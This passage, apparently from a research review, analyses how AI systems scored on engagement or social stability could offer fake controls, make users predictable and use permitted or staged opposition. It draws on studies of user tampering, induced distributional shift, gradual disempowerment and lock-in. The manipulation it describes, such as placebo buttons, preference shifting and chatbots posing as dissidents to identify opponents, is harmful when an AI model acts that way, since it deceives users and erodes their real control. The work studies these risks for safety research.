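| Real choice | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent choice | 0.8 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.8 | 16 | 8.2 |

Apparent choice has the highest total, at 16, and the swap in Everitt and colleagues' definition shows where the value comes from. If the user has the feeling she would have had under open steering, with everything else about apparent choice unchanged, she stays with probability 0.70 and the total drops from 16 to 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The system therefore gains a lot from her feeling free. If instead her feeling is unchanged but she has the effective control that the working button gives, earnings fall to 0.5 and the total to 10, assuming that the whole difference in earnings comes from her control.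 The system therefore also has an incentive to keep her effective control low.

The ranking changes if the system optimises only for the first period. Open steering then scores best, because the users it drives away haven't left yet. With a horizon of two periods, apparent choice is slightly ahead, by 1.56 to 1.53. Real choice overtakes open steering only at six periods, by 2.649 to 2.647. If a period is a week, a company that decides what to launch from one-week experiments would choose open steering, even if its executives care about the next ten years.

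In the toy model, a short horizon removes the incentive to keep up a pretence of control, but it also removes the incentive to give people real control, which benefits the system only if they stay.

Open steering is also worth most if people have nowhere else to go. An employer might require staff to use a particular program, or a town might have only one provider of some service. If users stay with probability 0.95 whatever the system does, open steering is worth 18 and there is no need to pretend to offer a choice. But even a slight freedom to leave makes the pretence worthwhile. If the probability of staying under open steering falls below about 0.944, only 0.6 percentage points less than under the other policies, apparent choice is worth more. Real choice is worth more than open steering only if that probability falls below 0.91.

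Users may also find out that the button is fake. Suppose there is a chance *q* in each period that a user discovers the pretence, and that she leaves when she does. The probability that she stays becomes 0.95 × (1 − q), and apparent choice is worth the same as real choice when

0.8 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)) = 10

This gives a *q* of about 3.2 percent. Above that, real choice scores best. At that rate, about four users in ten would discover the pretence before leaving for some other reason, so the pretence could score worse than real choice even if most users went on believing in the button. If users who found out became as likely to leave as those under open steering, instead of leaving at once, the threshold would rise to about 3.9 percent. It would be lower if people who found out also warned others.

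Real choice may retain more users than a convincing pretence of it. A user who can actually get rid of diet videos may enjoy the service more, even if she never checks whether the button works. If that raised her probability of staying from 0.95 to 0.97, real choice would be worth 16.7, more than apparent choice would be worth even with no risk of discovery. A company could easily miss a gain of two percentage points in a short experiment, and would then conclude that apparent choice was better.

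The model also treats the policies as alternatives, but a feed could combine them. It might let users switch off cookery videos, which earn little, but ignore their attempts to switch off diet videos. Users would then have real control only where their choices reduce the feed's earnings least. This combination would probably be harder to detect than a pure placebo, because users would have seen the button work.

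### Making people predictable

The toy model takes the user's tastes as given, but a system can also gain by changing them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that maximising clicks involves more than finding out what people like and showing it to them: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The system can then show a predictable user things that she is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, so the system gains by making people more extreme. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post from 2021, quotes this passage and questions it.

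Suppose a feed shows one video a day to a user who wants comedy on some days and drama on others, and who clicks whenever she gets the kind she wants and never otherwise. If she is equally likely to want either each day and the system can't predict which, it gets a click half the time, whatever it shows. If she came to want comedy on nine days out of ten, the system could show comedy every day and get a click 90 percent of the time. The extra clicks would come from her being easier to predict, not from her liking videos more.

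This relies on the system not knowing what she wants today. Ward and colleagues use an example with the same two genres, in which the recommender can infer the user's preference from past interactions. It gets a click every time by showing her what she wants, so it would gain nothing by making her more predictable. (Their recommender can do equally well with addictive videos that she watches whatever her preference, because its score is the same either way.)

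The system could also let her choose. If the feed had a working button for choosing comedy or drama and she used it every day, the system would get a click every day without changing her tastes. Real choice can therefore serve an engagement goal regardless of how free she feels, because the system can use her choices to decide what to show. But if she used the button on only 60 percent of days and the system had to guess on the others, it would get a click 80 percent of the time. Changing her tastes would then score better, because it would get a click 90 percent of the time. Convenient controls may therefore matter, because the system has more to gain from making people predictable when they don't bother to use the controls.

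How far Russell's argument applies to actual systems depends on how far ahead they optimise. A system scored only on the next click gains nothing by changing later ones. The argument also depends on whether people with extreme views are easier to predict, and someone who reads only moderate editorials is as easy to predict as someone who reads only radical ones. Franklin (2022), in slides for an AI safety workshop, agrees that changes in users' preferences benefit a system's owners mainly by making users more predictable, and notes that the owners often don't intend these changes. Russell's argument shows at most that a system has an incentive to change its users. Researchers have since studied whether recommenders learn to do so, which some of them call user tampering. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes one such study that included Russell among the researchers.

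A predictable person can generally still feel free over time. People usually feel free when they can do what they want, so someone who has come to want comedy nearly every day can feel free while she keeps getting it. Rousseau's pupil was predictable in this way, and he felt free. If a feed could shift a user's tastes like this without her noticing, it might earn as much as open steering does while retaining users as well as real choice does. In the toy model, such a policy would be worth 18.

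A conflict can arise when the user notices the prediction. She may find it unpleasant that the feed guesses her mood correctly every evening, or get bored with comedy and notice that she no longer sees anything else. A system with a long horizon would have some incentive to mix in an occasional surprise to avoid this. The feed would feel less narrow and lose only a few clicks, but the surprises would do little to restore her earlier tastes.

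### Must optimisation remove human control?

The arguments so far concern systems that serve somebody else's objective. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, raise the same worry about systems that try to do what people intend. They argue that alignment with human intent, which many researchers regard as the main goal of AI safety, is not enough because people's intentions can be influenced. They use "human agency" to mean roughly people's power to choose and achieve their own goals, including goals they may have later.

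The paper distinguishes that power from the feeling of having it. It argues that evolution gave people a feeling of control over their choices because the feeling was a good enough proxy for real control. For most of human history, what people intended and what was good for them stayed closely linked. A far more capable AI could weaken this link, so that people have less power over the world but feel just as much in control. The paper suggests that an AI may even maximise the feeling of intent while removing the real power. In the button diagram, the arrow from effective control to felt freedom would then be too weak for the score to give a system any reason to preserve the control.

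This seems possible, but Mitelut and colleagues make a stronger claim. A LessWrong summary of their paper states that AI systems "are guaranteed to optimize for decreased human agency" and that people will lose control by design rather than by accident, even if no system ever seeks power for itself. To support a guarantee, the paper would need to show that, at least under some stated conditions, a system that serves human intent but has no separate goal of protecting human agency ends up reducing it.

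The formal argument treats a person's agency as a sum over her possible goals. Each goal contributes an amount that depends on how well she can still pursue it. After an action by the AI, the contributions change, and Mitelut and colleagues propose a penalty for any that fall:

penalised agency = Σ (Uᵢ × contribution of goal *i* after the action)

Uᵢ is 1 if the action leaves the contribution of goal *i* at least as high as before. Otherwise it is a penalty factor, which can be set as low as minus infinity to rule out any loss. A safe AI would have to consider this quantity separately from how well its actions match human intent.

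For the accountant who was thinking of becoming a nurse, suppose accounting contributes 5 to her agency, nursing 4 and moving abroad 3. If the career adviser's reading list cuts nursing's contribution from 4 to 1, and the penalty factor is −1, her penalised agency is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7. But if the adviser destroys the nursing option, the penalty is −1 × 0 = 0 and the total is 8. Removing an option can therefore score better than damaging it. In the summary, the AI also minimises the combined quantity, although the aim requires it to maximise agency. Both slips look fixable. The first, for example, could be fixed by basing the penalty on how much a contribution has fallen.

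A larger problem is that the equations define agency and how a system could protect it, but they don't derive that a system without the extra term would reduce it. That claim rests on a verbal argument that a system balancing many human goals will keep trading away some of them for others that are easier to satisfy, and that each trade shrinks the range of options. This may well happen, but it depends on how much weight the neglected goals have and how steeply their value rises as they become scarce. For example, someone with only one free evening left in the week may be less willing to give it up than she was to give up the first of seven.

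*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a human who gives a robot a single proxy for what she values, to optimise for all time, and proves that this reliably leaves her worse off than she was at the start. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, which readers can examine and dispute. Mitelut and colleagues offer no comparable theorem about agency.

They do offer simulations, in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions and learns their values by temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate a little after each new reward. In the long run all four actions are equally rewarding, so no way of choosing among them is better than another. Their values drift at random, and an AI works out which action is currently best, suggests it, and nudges its value upwards. Although the nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the drift, after 10,000 steps the person almost always chooses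 the same action.

A nudge this small can matter because it doesn't cancel out. If each random step moves a value up or down by one unit, 10,000 steps typically carry it about 100 units from where it started. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit that always favoured the same action would add up to 50 units over the same number of steps. The nudge also reinforces itself, since a favoured action becomes more valuable and so more likely to be suggested next.

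But Mitelut and colleagues wrote the nudge into the program. The simulated AI did not learn it as a way to score better, so the simulation can't show that intent-aligned systems converge on it. It shows that if a system nudges people this way, their choices narrow. They could equally have programmed the AI to suggest actions without changing what they were worth, or to nudge the neglected ones. The program also has no variable for how free the person feels, so it doesn't test the claim that people can still feel free when they have lost the power to choose.

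The simulated person may not have lost effective control either. The other three actions remain available, and choosing one would still change what happens. She favours one action because the AI has raised its value, which is closer to a preference shift than to a disconnected button. She also collects much more reward than she would without the AI. Whether she is worse off depends on whether options she no longer uses have value of their own. Mitelut and colleagues think they do, partly because a person may need them later, but in their simulation she has no later need for them.

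In another version, the AI kept a fixed picture of the person's original values, and her choices narrowed in much the same way. This bears on a fix that Everitt and colleagues suggest, in which designers reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The fix, an early example of what researchers now call path-specific objectives, removes the incentive to change the user's opinions but does not stop the recommender from changing them by accident. The simulated AI narrowed people's choices without any incentive to do so, which suggests that removing incentives may not be enough to protect people's options. This result seems more useful than the claim of necessity.

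The summary also argues that prediction by itself takes away agency, because being able to predict what someone will do reduces her power over her world. It cites research on decoding people's decisions from brain activity, in some cases apparently before they were aware of them. But a friend who can predict that you will order the soup doesn't reduce your power. Prediction reduces a person's power mainly when the predictor's interests conflict with hers, as when a chess opponent anticipates her moves.

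A reader on LessWrong objected that wanting to have choices is an ordinary human value, so an AI that learned human values should learn this one too. The reply was that agency needs priority over other values, probably outside the ordinary optimisation, because otherwise optimisation pressure will wear it down. According to the reply, human values are also flexible, and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shift. This is a good answer if the AI changes people's values while learning them, but it is less convincing if the AI learns them once, gives heavy weight to people's wish to keep their options, and has little influence on what they want.

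The toy model contains a counterexample to any general claim that optimisers must remove control. With a 5 percent risk of discovery, a system that optimises only for viewing time scores best by giving users a working button, even though its objective has no separate term for their agency. Mitelut and colleagues could fairly answer that a superhuman system would be much better at avoiding discovery, which is why their argument concerns such systems. The conclusion then depends on how well people can find out what the system is doing to them, and on whether they can still leave.

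The conference version, *Position* (2024), is more careful in its abstract, which calls the preservation of long-term agency a standard that "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for". *Position* still says in its introduction that intent-aligned systems converge on the loss of agency by design, and it appeals to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Goodhart's law is a good reason to expect trouble when a system optimises what people say they want, but it doesn't imply that people will lose control or that they will go on feeling free.

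## Why a stability-seeking ruler may permit or stage opposition

No known AI system has a society's stability as its goal, so the nearest evidence comes from human governments. Many rulers who wanted above all to stay in power have left some critics alone, and a few have invented critics of their own. *Permitted opposition* is real dissent that a ruler could suppress but tolerates because it is useful. *Staged opposition* is dissent created or directed by the party it appears to oppose. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a human ruler depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers whom an AI system might not need. But political scientists have explained in some detail why opposition can be useful to rulers, and one can ask whether each reason would also apply to an AI system.

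### What suppression hides from the ruler

The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but leaving it out could get him into trouble. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for cases like this, where people misrepresent in public what they want because honesty would have bad consequences for them. If every shop window in the street carries the slogan, the ruler can't tell which shopkeepers believe it.

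Kuran's model of revolutions gives each person a threshold, the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person will join. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent, the first person protests alone, which puts the opposition at 10 percent, and nobody else joins. If a small grievance lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, she joins, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Until she joined, an outside observer could not have seen that anything had changed.

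The participants may be no better informed than the ruler. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 percent said a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

Suppression therefore prevents open unrest but makes it harder for a ruler to know whether people are content. An AI system scored on the absence of unrest would have the same problem, because it would score equally well in a contented society and in one where a single new grievance could start a revolt.

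### When permission pays

An authoritarian government without competitive elections, a free press or independent associations struggles to find out which groups have become dangerously discontented and which local officials are behaving badly. *Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen, 2013) models how such a government can get some of this information by tolerating small protests over narrow economic matters, such as unpaid wages. The angriest groups identify themselves by protesting, and the government can then deal with their complaints.

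A much simpler version of this reasoning, with invented numbers, shows when permission pays. Suppose that a discontented group eventually costs the government 100 units if nobody deals with it, while a concession that satisfies a group costs 20. Each protest causes 10 units of disruption. Tolerating protest also costs 3 units per group whether or not the group protests, because people learn that they can organise. The average costs per group are then:

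| Share of groups that are discontented | Do nothing | Concede to every group | Permit protest and concede to protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| 70% | 70 | 20 | 24 |

Permitting opposition is the government's cheapest option when between about 4 and 57 percent of groups are discontented. Below that range, discontent is too rare to be worth looking for. Above it, the government may as well assume that every group is discontented and pay them all, or suppress them all if that costs less. Lorentzen reaches a similar result, with protests most frequent at intermediate levels of discontent. A rise in protests therefore need not mean that a regime is about to fall.

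The scheme relies on contented groups staying at home. If anyone could safely get a concession by marching, the government couldn't tell which groups were discontented, so protest has to remain somewhat risky even when the government wants it to happen. Protests must also stay separate, because a government can pay off one factory's workers, but if they discover that workers at many other factories have the same complaint, they may ask for something larger.

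The press poses a similar problem for rulers. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) considers a ruler who needs to know whether his officials are doing their jobs. He could ask a secret service, but its agents can strike a deal with the officials they watch, and preventing this is costly. He could instead allow free media, which gather information from many people and so are harder for an official to buy off. But readers who learn how badly things are going also learn that others are angry, which helps them act together against the ruler.

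Free media are not worth this risk to a ruler who has little need for good officials. A ruler funded by oil can tolerate an incompetent tax office, so the model predicts less media freedom in resource-rich countries. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* finds this pattern both when comparing countries and in data that follow countries over time. A cheaper or more trustworthy secret service would presumably have the same effect as oil, and AI could plausibly provide one.

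In both models, permitted opposition gives people some effective control. Workers who protest get their wages, and newspaper readers get better officials. But a ruler may also gain from opposition that changes nothing, if its existence impresses people. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) argues that many recent dictators have survived by persuading the public that they are competent, whether or not they are. In its model, citizens can't observe a ruler's competence, so they judge it from their living standards, state propaganda and what well-informed members of the elite tell them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the elite's silence.

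Some rulers imitate democracy partly because silence from the press reassures people only if they think the press could have spoken. A ruler therefore gains by controlling the press without appearing to. Peru in the 1990s came close to this. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of intelligence under President Alberto Fujimori, kept records of his bribes, which the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido later studied. He paid the owner of a television channel roughly a hundred times what he paid a judge or a politician, but left some critical newspapers and a small cable channel alone because few people saw them. The cable channel's small audience stopped protecting the government in September 2000, when the channel broadcast a video that everyone wanted to watch, of Montesinos bribing a congressman. Within weeks the government was collapsing.

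### What Chinese censors removed

The best-known test of which opposition a government tolerates is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). It examines whether censors aim to remove criticism of the state or to remove anything, critical or not, that might bring people together outside the government's control.

The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors had read them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts on 85 topics. Censors, who worked mostly by hand, removed about 13 percent of posts, usually within a day.

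To see what attracted the censors, the researchers looked for bursts, sudden rises in the number of posts on a topic. They found 87 and matched each to an event, such as a protest, a new policy or the release of a video game. For each burst, they took the percentage of posts removed during it and subtracted the percentage removed at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. During the collective-action events, censors removed posts supporting the government as well as posts attacking it.

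Some of the removed material had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to buy it, and censors deleted the discussion. They also deleted local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist, apparently because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government supported him.

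King and colleagues could not observe posts that people were too frightened to write, or those that websites blocked before publication. In a follow-up experiment published in *Science* in 2014, the same researchers submitted their own posts to about a hundred sites and again found that censorship depended more on collective action than on criticism. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. If so, the censors were tolerating feedback the government had requested, a narrower freedom than the original result suggests.

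These results fit Lorentzen's account, in which separate complaints are useful to a ruler and coordinated ones are dangerous, but they don't establish why criticism stays online. Censors may have had more urgent things to delete. The results also don't show whether complaining achieved anything. A field experiment by Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) provides better evidence on that. They posted requests for help on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third of the counties replied to an ordinary request. A request that mentioned possible collective action got considerably more replies, while one whose writer claimed to be a loyal Party member did not. A government that values stability may therefore give some effective control to its people, but mostly to those who can threaten that stability.

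A ruler can also withdraw permission to protest. Cai and Chen (2022) argue that under Xi Jinping, who became leader in 2012, the central government has put social control first and signalled that it will tolerate coercion by local governments. Large protests have been uncommon in recent years.

### Governments that invent their opponents

A government that can gain from real critics might gain more from fake ones that it can stop at any time. Chinese authorities publish large numbers of posts while posing as ordinary citizens, and many observers assumed that these posts argued with critics. King, Pan and Roberts tested this in 2017 using nearly 44,000 such posts from the leaked emails of a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province. They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

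The people who wrote the leaked posts almost never argued with anyone, and they did not pose as opponents. About four in five posts were what the researchers called cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Many appeared in bursts when officials had reason to fear unrest, which suggests that they were meant to change the subject. So the largest known programme of fabricated political speech is no evidence that governments routinely stage dissent online. However, an operation that did imitate dissidents might protect its emails better and so be less likely to be exposed by a leak.

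Well-documented cases predate the internet. In 1921 the Soviet secret police took control of a supposed underground monarchist organisation, now known as the Trust, and used it to approach exiles who wanted to overthrow the Bolsheviks. The Trust's agents assured the exiles that it was strong and growing, and that violence would spoil its plans. They lured the British agent Sidney Reilly across the border in 1925, and the secret police shot him. The exiled politician Vasily Shulgin toured the country as the Trust's guest and wrote a book about the revival he had seen. He sent his hosts the manuscript to check for anything that might endanger them, so the secret police edited it. The deception lasted until 1927, when one of the agents fled to Finland and exposed it.

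Staged opposition doesn't always stay under control. Around 1901 Sergei Zubatov, the head of the tsarist secret police in Moscow, began to organise workers' societies that would seek better conditions without challenging the tsar. The societies attracted workers with real complaints and gave them the organisation they needed to act together. Some members joined a general strike in Odessa in 1903, and Zubatov lost his job. A priest named Georgy Gapon led a similar organisation in St Petersburg, with police support, and in January 1905 he marched its members to the Winter Palace with a petition. Troops fired on them, and a revolution followed.

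### Which uses would survive better surveillance

In these cases, opposition helped rulers gather information, defuse anger, gain legitimacy or identify opponents. An AI with detailed surveillance and good predictions would probably still need opposition for some of these purposes but not others.

A ruler's willingness to permit opposition for the information it provides depends largely on the cost of tolerating it. The GDELT Project's *Measuring The Tolerance Of The State* describes an economic model in which a regime represses an anticipated protest if the protest is likely enough. The threshold is the regime's tolerance, which is the cost of repression divided by the cost of a protest. Suppose repression costs 3 units per town and a protest costs 10, so the regime acts when the probability exceeds 30 percent. If ten towns each have a 20 percent chance of a protest, repressing all ten would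 cost 30, while waiting would cost 20 on average, so the regime waits. If a prediction system could identify the two towns that were going to protest, the regime could repress only those two, at a cost of 6. Some dissent that looks permitted has therefore survived only because the ruler couldn't predict it, and better prediction would end it.

There is some evidence that surveillance already works in this way. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But this is evidence about suppressing protest, and a government can get better at breaking up protests without learning why people protest.

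Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in "Spirals of Delusion" (2022) that AI may make autocrats' misjudgements worse. In an autocracy, the data used for machine learning come from people who censor themselves and officials who report what their superiors want to hear. A system trained on such data can make the ruler's beliefs look objectively confirmed. Democracies also train systems on biased data, but elections, courts and newspapers give them other ways to discover mistakes. On this view, a ruler who replaced his critics with an algorithm would lose his best means of catching its errors.

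If the greengrocer knows that a system reads his messages as well as his shop window, he will falsify his preferences in both. A sufficiently good system might still detect his indifference from his face or his sleep, but it would have trouble learning what he would do in a crisis, because crises are rare and he may not know himself. Preventing protests also keeps the system from correcting its forecasts. When the police arrest the organisers of a march that it predicted, nobody finds out whether the march would have happened. A system that planned far enough ahead might therefore permit a few of the protests it predicted in order to test its forecasts.

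Surveillance can identify angry people but doesn't make them less angry, so it can't replace opposition as a release for anger. It is unclear whether opposition works as a release. In an experiment Brad Bushman published in 2002, students angered by an insult hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. They ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly. Protest marches differ because people also find allies there, but that probably makes them a worse release. (An engagement goal can still favour outrage, because outrage holds attention.) If complaining does calm people, it may be because they feel heard, in which case an AI could calm them with sympathetic replies that change nothing.

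Legitimacy depends on public opinion, and a ruler can't gain it by watching people more closely. Katerina Tertytchnaya studied authorised and unauthorised protests in Russia, partly through a survey experiment, and found that protesters became less able to win public support when the authorities refused permission. A permit system thus lets the ruler present some critics as acceptable and others as lawbreakers, which a general ban might not. In a study of China, Yongshun Cai describes how the central government also benefits from leaving protests to local authorities, because it can avoid the blame if they use force.

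An AI whose position depended on public acceptance would have the same reasons to keep some opposition visible. Real and fake critics would serve equally well until somebody exposed the fakes. AI makes fakes much easier to produce, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can detect artificial accounts. This use of opposition gives people the least effective control, because the opposition only has to be visible.

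Identifying opponents seems to be the function of opposition that surveillance is most likely to replace. The Soviet police needed years of pretence to learn what the exiles were planning, and would have learned it sooner with a system that could read the exiles' letters. Staged opposition might still be useful for testing people who have never said or done anything disloyal, because the ruler can invite them to join and see how they respond. A chatbot posing as a sympathetic dissident could invite everyone separately at very little cost.

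Rulers can't easily combine all these uses. A government that arrests everyone who attends a permitted protest will identify many opponents at the first protest but learn little from the second, because few people will come. An AI that watched people secretly could postpone this problem by not acting on most of what it learned.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Critics give a ruler valuable information because discontent can bring the ruler down. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes conditions under which discontent could not topple a ruler. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed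 to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

They reach this conclusion by going through the reasons that past states have fallen, including foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. A rebellion succeeds when soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or when it can defeat the forces that stay loyal. If AI systems that share the institution's goals replace the soldiers and police, nobody is left to change sides. The institution could also produce enough of these systems to outnumber everyone else, and could then carry out whatever surveillance it needed to stop rivals from building weapons or competing institutions. To guard against changes in the systems' goals, it could test them in simulations, reset them to earlier versions and let many copies vote on difficult decisions.

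This conflicts less with "Spirals of Delusion" than it first appears to, because Farrell, Newman and Wallace are concerned with rulers who can fall if they misread their people. An institution that no revolt could topple could misread its people badly and survive, so if stability were its only goal, it would have little use for permitted or staged opposition. But Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it, and their argument requires a way to make AI systems reliably share their builders' goals. A ruler who had automated the police but still depended on human engineers and taxpayers could fall by misreading the people.

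Extreme stability can also allow real choice. Finnveden and colleagues mention institutions that would resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting. They also describe a conflict that such an institution might face if it wants to keep its power, obey the population and avoid interfering with the population's beliefs. If a new technology leads people to want a different institution, the existing one must give up one of these aims. Interfering with beliefs is the option that would let it keep its power and still appear to obey.

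### Participation that continues in form

People could also lose influence without any ruler planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens reasonably well largely because they needed them as workers to tax, soldiers who might refuse to fire and officials who could use their judgement. Oil states show what happens when that need weakens, since governments that don't depend on taxes have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work and generate most of the revenue, every state might be in a similar position.

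Elections could continue throughout. "Democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful", Kulveit and colleagues write. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but would need further AI systems to understand what they were overseeing. Protest would lose its force because the state would depend less on people's cooperation and be better at predicting and pre-empting resistance. Voting would be like the button under the diet videos if it still worked as it always had, but the decisions that matter were made elsewhere. Voters might feel as free as before.

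This does not require an AI system that wants power. The paper attributes it to competition, in which companies and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. The paper supports this argument about incentives with historical parallels but does not measure the effect itself. The oil parallel is suggestive, but oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their revenue.

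The main criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper treats society as passive. The feedback loops in its scenario all make matters worse, and he thinks it leaves out those that would slow the process. New technologies have often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. People may also resist when they feel that a system is limiting their freedom, a response called reactance. Jedlička expects backlash or regulation in some countries and growing dependence in others.

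Jedlička is right that the scenario barely addresses conflict, but his examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. As he acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts, the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Reactance also requires people to notice that they have lost something, and voters whose elections continue on schedule may not notice for a long time.

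Jedlička's better argument comes from Kuran. If even the participants can't foresee a revolution, decades of apparent calm are weak evidence that people have accepted their situation, and the calm could end suddenly. Jedlička adds in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to anticipate or trigger such upheavals. An AI with a stability goal could have a reason to trigger a small revolt at a time of its choosing, if that drew out people who would otherwise have joined a larger one later.

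## What trained systems learn to do to users

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not learn to do it, so researchers train systems and observe what they learn. They mostly use simulated users, because training a system on real people to see whether it harms them would be slow and often unethical. The best-known experiments all use engagement goals or similar ones, such as predicting clicks or earning good ratings, and none uses a stability goal.

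### Short-sighted learners that act as if they looked ahead

Designers can try to remove the incentive to change users by scoring a recommender only on the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that the incentive can return when a second process tunes the recommender. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would find the behaviour given enough capacity and training, *hidden* if it would not, and *pursued* if the learner actually adopts the behaviour.

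They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The agents learned only from their current reward, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

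With population-based training added, the agents now often cooperated. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No agent had looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate were doing better when the method compared them, so it copied them. Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the best figures. A ranking model that predicts only the next click could therefore be part of a larger process that selects for models that change users.

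The incentive sometimes appeared even without a second process. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs when it was set to ignore future rewards. It mostly repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating again when the reward for the previous round's cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current move.

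Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site, where a recommender learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing users a type of article always made them more interested in it, and how often they came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Some shift was therefore certain, and they tested whether population-based training would increase it. With this training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

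One attempted remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none of them would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not on the news site.

### Recommenders that change what people like

The shift on the news site was built in, and training made it larger. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a recommender would learn a plan for changing its users. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward over time.

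They call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender can influence a user's hidden preferences (which the control-incentive criterion tests) and doing so would raise its expected reward. They say a recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

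The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

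The recommender learned a plan with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing responses to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same plan on users who weren't in its training. The centrist's preferences didn't respond to this treatment, and the recommender simply showed centrist posts.

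The second stage can increase total clicks. For the strong left user, each right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so showing eight of them loses 2.4 expected clicks. If those eight posts raised the chance of a click on left-wing posts from 40 to 75 percent (an invented effect, the largest that the limit allows), the last 15 posts would get 5.25 extra clicks.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had done best, performed about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the crude policy also tampers, since about a third of its random recommendations to a left-wing user would be right-wing posts. A fairer comparison would follow Kasirzadeh and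 Evans's second definition and retrain the recommender on users whose preferences never change.

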